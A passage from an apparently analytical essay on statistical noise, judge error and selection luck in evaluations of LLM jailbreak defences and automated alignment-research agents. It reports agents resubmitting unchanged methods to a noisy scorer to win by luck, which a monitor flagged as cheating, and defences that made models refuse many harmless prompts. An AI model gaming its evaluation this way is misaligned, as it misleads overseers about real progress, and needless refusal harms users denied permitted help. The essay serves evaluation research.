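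Rewording the judge's instructions causes a different kind of error. Weng and colleagues rewrote the safety policy, and three annotators confirmed that each new version kept the original meaning. For the four smaller judges, rewording changed 1.1% to 7.6% more verdicts than rerunning did. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front was often the most disruptive change, and for DeepSeek V3.2 it changed 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning did. For the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning did. Adding irrelevant notes, such as a version number, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of the smaller judges' verdicts. These changes were mostly from safe to unsafe, so the errors would not average out.

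### Judge errors that differ between two models

A judge that makes the same mistakes on both models distorts each score but rarely invents a gain. If its TPR (harmful answers caught) and FPR (harmless answers flagged) are the same for both models, then

measured gain = (TPR − FPR) × true gain

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the expected measured gain is 8.5 points when the true gain is 10 points, and zero when the true gain is zero.

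The protection disappears if the method changes the judge's error rates. Judging can then show a gap between two equally unsafe models, as in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, or hide a real gain. Suppose a method halves the harmful answers from 20% to 10%, but its unusual refusals raise the judge's FPR from 5% to 15%. With a TPR of 90%, the judge labels 22% of the untreated model's answers and 22.5% of the treated model's answers as harmful, which hides the true gain of 10 points. Collecting more labels from the same judge would not correct this error.

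*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a different paper from *The Coin Flip Judge?*, shows how badly judges can do on difficult answers. People labelled 6,642 answers that four models gave to HarmBench requests, with and without attacks. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, had flagged all of them as harmful, but the human labellers considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round. Four other judges then labelled a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average did only slightly better than chance.

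The sample leaves out every answer that StrongREJECT considered safe, including the plain refusals that judges usually recognise, so these results don't mean that a typical safety score is no better than chance. They do show that false alarms can make up a large part of a reported attack success rate. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The correction can only lower a rate, however, because nobody checked whether any of the answers that StrongREJECT considered safe were harmful.

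When measuring gains, the variation in a judge's accuracy between models matters more than its average accuracy. The HarmBench judge correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem, because they share mistakes. When the other judges were all wrong about an answer, the remaining one was usually wrong too. The study tested no defences, but a method paper by Beyer and colleagues came closer to doing so. It compared HarmBench's judge with StrongREJECT on about 5.3 million answers, and the gap between the two judges' attack success rates varied by up to 24% across four models that all derive from Mistral 7B.

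Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this kind of error for actual defences. Their judge sometimes refused to grade an answer, mostly when the attack had worked. It refused to grade 28 of the 300 answers from the undefended model and none from the model behind the guard. Counting the refusals as harmless answers would have lowered the undefended model's attack success rate from 74% to 66% and reduced the guard's measured gain by 8 points. One author then relabelled the answers on which the judge had refused or wavered, plus a sample of the clear ones, without knowing which defence had produced them. The new labels raised attack success by 0 to 6 points, depending on the defence. A change of that size could create or hide a small difference between two defences, but it hardly affects a fall from 74% to 3%.

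Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers check about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. A check of that size would find only large problems. If the judge mislabels about 10% of answers, checking 100 answers from each of two models would reliably detect a difference in the judge's error rates only if it were at least about 12 percentage points.

### A gain that repeated measurement cannot explain

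*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) proposes a method that needs no training and so has no training seed. The method looks for attention heads that react to a harmful word in the request, neurons that carry the refusal signal onwards, and heads that turn that signal into a refusal. It then multiplies the heads' output weights by 2 and, on some models, the neurons' by 1.5.

They tested six models on AdvBench requests with GCG, retargeting the attack at each edited model. The table shows the percentage of safe answers, so higher is better. The standard errors assume 100 requests per model, because all the published scores are whole percentages.

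| Model | Untreated | Edited | Gain ± standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77 | 98 | 21 ± 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53 | 87 | 34 ± 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 62 | 26 ± 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Guanaco 7B | 10 | 18 | 8 ± 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30 | 70 | 40 ± 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53 | 89 | 36 ± 5.9 | 6.1 |

The mean gain is 27.5 points, although the abstract gives 26.5. Chu, Sun and Weng also checked how stable the gains are over several seeds, but simple arithmetic is enough to show that, of the six models' gains, only Guanaco's could plausibly be noise. If every answer were a coin toss, the difference between two scores on 100 prompts would have a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The other five models' gains are about three to six times as large.

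The paper also reports GCG scores for the six untreated models from an earlier experiment. These scores differ from those in the table by 0 to 5 points, presumably because the researchers ran the attack again. The typical (root-mean-square) difference is 3.4 points, close to the 3.8 points that Alotaibi and Ahmed's correlation implies for 100 requests.

In that earlier experiment, the attacks were aimed at the untreated models, and the best edited models gave safe answers 86% of the time on average. Against attacks aimed at the edited models, the average was 71%. Reusing the old attacks would have overstated the method's safety by 15 points, which is several times the noise from rerunning an attack.

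As a side effect, five of the six edited models refused more often than before on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound risky. The increases ranged from 6.5 to 16.7 points, and each was at least 3 standard errors. The sixth model, Llama 2, refused 5.2 points less. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 32% to 48%, though Chu, Sun and Weng call the increases modest.

### How much the noise matters

Beyer and colleagues argue that errors from small benchmarks, inconsistent attacks, unrealistic sampling and unreliable judges compound, and sometimes make it impossible to compare methods fairly. They want researchers to compare attacks at equal budgets or equal success rates, report results from more than one popular judge, and try out ideas on a small fixed subset of a benchmark but base main claims on the full set.

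They also give arguments against their own position. Small benchmarks make research faster and more affordable, and they are good enough when the effect is large. Because language is ambiguous, a perfectly objective judge may be impossible, and researchers keep improving the judges they have. Image generation advanced quickly even though its standard measures were biased and often didn't match human perception. On this view, noisy tests need not stop progress in safety either.

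The argument about large effects is correct, since a 40-point gain is at least 4 standard errors even on 50 prompts, but it doesn't apply to leads of a few points over a rival method. The comparison with image generation is less convincing, because people can see whether pictures have improved. Hardly anyone would notice in ordinary use that a model's rate of harmful answers under attack had fallen from 4% to 2%.

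The objection that repetition takes too much compute applies mainly to the attack. By Beyer and colleagues' count, GCG at its default settings uses 256,000 forward passes for each prompt, and the test then needs one answer and one label. Nine more answers of 500 tokens each would add 4,500 forward passes, less than 2% of the total, and would require nine more labels.

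## What remains of a gain on fresh tests

Repeating a test with new answers or a new run of the attack keeps the original team's other choices the same. A stricter test is for another team to measure the gain in its own set-up, or for researchers to use prompts that weren't used to decide which method to publish.

### Eleven published defences on the same prompts

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven published defences on six open models. None of the defences retrains the model. Some filter the request or the answer, some alter the request, and others ask the model to examine the user's intention first. The researchers sent XSTest's unsafe requests to each model, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the model refused. The paper reports 250 requests, but its percentages fit a total of 200. For five of the defences, the table shows the percentage of unsafe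 requests that the model did not refuse.

| Model | No defence | Self-Defend | Intention Analysis | PriorityGoal | SmoothLLM | Self-Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2 Lite | 18.1 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 24.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 25.6 | 7.0 | 31.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 10.6 | 27.5 | 31.2 |
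| Phi 3.5 Mini | 31.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 28.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 18.6 | 11.0 | 19.1 |

The eleven defences give 65 results rather than 66, because one defence doesn't work with Gemma. The rate fell in 42 of them, rose in 22 and stayed the same in one. By the unpaired formula with 200 requests, 14 of the improvements are significant, six of them from Self-Defend. Five results, from three defences, are significantly worse than no defence. If none of the defences had any effect, chance would produce one or two significant results in each direction.

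PriorityGoal had the lowest rate of the eleven defences on DeepSeek, 10.6 points below the untreated model. On Llama it raised the rate by 18.1 points, or 5 standard errors. A paper that tested only DeepSeek would have reported a real gain and missed the increase on Llama.

The 46 non-significant results are weaker evidence. With 200 requests and a starting rate of 15%, the test could reliably detect only drops of about 9 points or more. The test also used plain requests, while many of the defences target jailbreaks, so SmoothLLM's nearly unchanged rates don't contradict its original claims.

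The best scores also came with side effects. Self-Defend cut Gemma's rate of unsafe answers to zero but also made the model fully refuse more than half of XSTest's harmless prompts. PPL, a filter that blocks improbable-looking text, lowered the rate of unsafe answers by at most 3.5 points and refused many ordinary questions. SmoothLLM, which processes each prompt several times, used the most computing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that the original papers usually measured only some of these effects.

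*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison of 11 models, 20 attacks, nine defences and three judges, all on the same 100 harmful requests. Its 166,200 recorded answers correspond to about 1,660 combinations. Matching the results request by request showed that a defence sometimes turns a safe answer into a harmful one, which a lower average attack success rate can hide. They also found that a low attack success rate can mean that the model failed to carry out a rewritten request, so the apparent safety might disappear in a more capable model. HarmBench's judge could also give a different verdict on an identical answer when they changed the accompanying description of the forbidden behaviour.

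With 100 requests, the smallest unpaired difference from a 50% baseline that a test of one combination can reliably detect is about 19 points. Patterns across many combinations are therefore more reliable than the result for any single combination. Hong and colleagues advise against ranking methods without stating the full set-up.

### How far two laboratories disagree

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a second laboratory can match published attack success rates. They used AI agents to write new code for 30 published attacks, then ran each attack against the model its paper had used, with the same dataset and, where feasible, the same judge. The new success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, so the original papers did not exaggerate on average. The differences for individual attacks ranged from −16 to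 +20 points. Their average size was 5.7 points, and their root mean square, which gives large differences more weight, was 8.1 points.

Part of this gap is sampling noise. Seventeen of the 30 new rates are even whole percentages, as they would be in a test on 50 requests. If each lab had picked its own 50 requests, chance would produce a root-mean-square gap of about 6.7 points. If both had used the same 50 and their results were as correlated as Alotaibi and Ahmed's reruns, chance would produce 4.1 points, and differences in code and settings would have to contribute about 7.

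Some gaps are too large to be due to chance under any assumption. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the official code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with a published average of 77.0%. For one attack, the two versions differed by 48.6 points. Even if every result were a coin toss, the difference between two rates on 50 requests would have a standard deviation of only 10 points.

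The 30 published gaps also make agreement look somewhat better than it would be at a first attempt. When a new version fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, the agents tried to repair it, which reduced the average shortfall for the six attacks concerned from 16.2 to 7.6 points. The agents did not re-examine versions that did better than the original paper.

These are success rates of attacks on undefended models, so they give only a rough idea of how much two tests of a defence would differ. But a laboratory that builds a weak version of an attack will overrate any defence it tests with that version. The same disagreement between tests can distort a comparison when a paper copies a rival's score instead of measuring it again. DACE's 2.9-point lead on Llama over a copied score for MAGIC is much smaller than the typical gap here.

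### Why the best of many attempts looks too good

Researchers often try many versions of a method and publish the best. Suppose they test 160 methods that have no effect at all, with independent errors. Every measured gain is then pure error, and the highest of them is expected to be

best of n ≈ Φ⁻¹((n − 0.375) / (n + 0.25)) standard errors

where Φ⁻¹(x) is the point below which a share x of a normal distribution lies. For 160 methods this gives about 2.7 standard errors. Around four useless methods would pass the usual line of 1.96, and the chance that at least one does is 98%. Most of the inflation comes early, with 1.2 standard errors for five attempts and 1.5 for ten. On a 400-prompt benchmark with a 50% failure rate, the standard error of one score is 2.5 points, so the best of 160 useless methods would appear to gain 6.7 points.

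In practice the errors are not independent, because all the methods are tested on the same prompts. An error that raises every score equally doesn't change the differences between them. If the errors have a correlation of r, the expected lead of the best method over the average is multiplied by √(1 − r), so it falls from 2.7 to 1.9 standard errors when r is 0.5.

The inflation also matters less when the methods truly differ. If their true gains have a standard deviation of τ and each measurement has a standard error of s, both roughly normal, then

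expected true gain = average gain + (measured gain − average gain) × τ² / (τ² + s²)

If s is 2.5 points and τ is 10 points, 94% of the winner's lead over the average is real. If τ is only 1 point, 14% of the lead is real. A search among very different ideas can therefore find a method that works, while the winner among many small adjustments to one method leads mostly by luck.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in prompt tuning, where a program tries many prompts on a benchmark and keeps the best. The study used simulations and also tuned prompts for eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The winning prompt's score could be too high, and correcting it could change whether the tuned prompt appeared to beat the default one.

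Their remedy, SIREN, starts from a fixed shortlist and a fresh set of questions. It splits the questions at random many times, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the weighted result. In the main experiments, the weights are proportional to e raised to the candidate's score, which lies between 0 and 1, so a candidate that scores 70% gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 60%. SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and some of the difference from the winner's score may come from this averaging rather than from luck. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate need not match the performance of the prompt the tuner returns. A researcher who plans to use only that prompt can get a more direct answer by testing it on fresh questions.

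### Ten searches with a hidden test

The study of automated researchers by Chen and colleagues is unusually informative about selection, because it records every attempt. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the shared leaderboard, proposed a method and trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks and returned the scores, but never the test prompts. The overall score was the geometric mean of the headroom closed, c, on each of k benchmarks:

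score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_k)^(1/k)

A method scores zero unless it improves every benchmark, so one lucky result isn't enough to win. The table lists the number of methods tried, the winner's score and the held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw.

| Alignment failure | Methods tried | Headroom closed | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
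| Deception | 163 | 82% | DeceptionBench |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | InjecAgent |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | StrongREJECT |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Scenes with two people |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | Cases under European privacy law |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Unseen text adventures |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | SummEdits |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Science questions |
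| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | SYCON-Bench |

The benchmarks average about 200 items, so we can roughly estimate how much luck could contribute. If a model starts at 50%, one score has a standard error of 3.5 points, or 7% of the headroom. Averaging over three benchmarks reduces this to 4%, so the best of 160 useless methods would appear to close about 11% of the headroom. For a model that starts at 80%, the figure is 22% because less headroom remains. These estimates use the ordinary average. The geometric mean is never higher, so they are somewhat too high, but they also leave out training noise, which would raise them.

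Nine of the ten winning methods closed at least 39% of the headroom, well above these figures. The gain on sycophancy is more doubtful. The winning method there closed a geometric mean of 26% of the headroom across three benchmarks, with 68% on one and 33% on another. This implies only about 8% on the third, which is too little to distinguish from zero with 200 items.

### What the held-out check rules out

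The top method on each of the ten leaderboards beat the untreated model on the held-out benchmark. If these methods had led only by luck, each would have had roughly an even chance of doing so, and all ten would have succeeded about once in 1,024 times. Selection luck therefore can't explain the gains as a whole. Memorised test prompts can't explain them either, because the agents had no access to the held-out data.

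The check is less good at showing how widely a method works. To test a narrower target, Chen and colleagues let a team of agents optimise against prompt injection on just one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom there and 69.4% on InjecAgent, a held-out benchmark. On the other two prompt-injection benchmarks, also held out, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%. A researcher with only InjecAgent as a fresh test would have concluded that the gain carried over almost completely.

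A similar experiment with jailbreaks gives the clearest comparison between optimised and fresh benchmarks. Each of three eight-agent teams optimised a different benchmark, and together the teams trained and scored 453 methods. For each team, the middle column shows how much of the headroom the median agent's best method closed.

| Benchmark the team optimised | Headroom closed on it | Winner's average change on three unseen refusal benchmarks |
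|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | within 3 points of zero |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | within 3 points of zero |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | within 3 points of zero |

These gains are far too large to come from selecting lucky results, but almost none of them carried over, because the methods had learned something specific to one benchmark. In the main searches, requiring improvement on several benchmarks at once probably prevented this, and may have mattered more than the held-out test.

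The held-out benchmarks also differ in how fresh they are. DeceptionBench is a separate dataset, but the held-out items for power seeking and privacy come from the same collections as some of the optimised items. A weakness shared by a whole collection, such as a biased scoring rule, could affect both the held-out and the optimised items.

### Audits and larger models

For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods and kept the one with the best held-out score for the next tests. Because the held-out benchmark had helped to choose the method, a fresh test had to come from elsewhere. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test and rates its worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. Models treated with the chosen methods did better than untreated models for almost every failure and conversation length.

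For two failures, they also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard, with 100 conversations per method.

| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| At the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For deception, the winner's rating is 1.8 points below the untreated model's. If the two ratings are about equally precise, that is roughly 4 standard errors, so the gain is real. But the winner did no better than a method from the middle of the leaderboard. The 95% interval for the difference between them is from 0.7 points in the winner's favour to 1.1 points against it. For prompt injection, the middle method gained 6.2 points, compared with the winner's 6.6.

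Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that small models may be unable to get much safer, or that returns may be diminishing steadily. Selection luck would also produce this pattern, since the methods at the top of a leaderboard tend to be those with the most favourable errors. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell these explanations apart. The same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, conducted and rated the audits, so its biases could affect every result.

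The gains also persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Each of these tests required a new training run, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain all ten gains.

In a further experiment, twelve agents spent a week optimising the Petri ratings of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, so Petri was no longer a fresh test. The agents made 227 submissions, which also had to avoid a significant increase in over-refusal. Of the 90 rejected, 84 failed that requirement. The winner passed it by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. When higher safety scores tend to come with more refusals, the best submission that passes is likely to be one whose measured over-refusal was low by chance.

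### A loss that the capability check let through

Every method also had to pass tests of knowledge (300 questions), mathematics (200) and instruction following (200). The evaluator rejected a method only if the 95% interval for its score lay entirely below the untreated model's interval. When two scores have equal standard errors, their intervals separate only if the gap is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, rather than the usual 1.96, so a method could lose as much as 11 to 13 points and still pass.

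Instruction following fell for all ten winners. Five of them dropped by 9.5 to 12.0 points, at least 1.9 standard errors each. The ten results are not independent, because they share prompts and some of the untreated models, but a fall in every one is very unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues admit that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. Yet they write "preserving general capability" in their abstract, though the web version has "largely preserving".

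### Human ideas and lucky resubmissions

The study trained each of the 30 rival methods from human researchers with three seeds, which reduces the influence of a lucky or unlucky run. It describes no such repeats for the agents' winning methods.

On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the headroom and the agents' best method closed 67%, a 57-point lead that is too large for selection luck to explain. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%, and by the rough estimate above, luck could explain much or all of that 14-point lead.

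Repeating the whole search would change the results too. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with some of the agents' tools removed. After 150 methods, the score was 23.3% with all the tools, 17.1% when the agents couldn't see each other's results, and 29.4% without internet access. They do not treat these scores as a ranking, because each version ran once and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than these gaps.

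Some agents also tried to exploit the noise. An automated monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of these were resubmissions of an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. The monitor is a language model and could have missed others. One agent described the scoring in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one resubmission reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported winner. Retesting is good practice if the researcher averages the scores, but keeping the highest of five inflates the score by an expected 1.2 standard errors of the noise between tests.

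### A smaller search with outside benchmarks

Anthropic's research fellows had built a similar agent a few months earlier. The agent in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) starts from one example of bad behaviour, writes related training and test prompts, and tries 30 combinations of training settings. It sets aside some kinds of prompts entirely to test how well the fix carries over.

They then tested two of the resulting Qwen2.5 7B models on benchmarks from other researchers. Sycophantic answers fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, and political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. The published margins of 2.3 to 2.5 points are consistent with one standard error on about 400 questions, so both gains exceed 7 standard errors. Luck in selecting from 30 attempts does not plausibly explain gains this large on outside benchmarks.

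How much sycophancy remained depended heavily on the test. After training, the failure rate was 5.3% on prompts that the agent had written and set aside, and 42.0% on the outside benchmark. The two tests define sycophancy differently, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a developer who saw only the first might have thought the problem was almost solved. The gain was also smaller on another model, Llama 3.1 8B. There the agent used ordinary data for 85% of the training to stop the model from losing other abilities, and Zhang, Sleight and Benton report that sycophancy fell by just over 2%.
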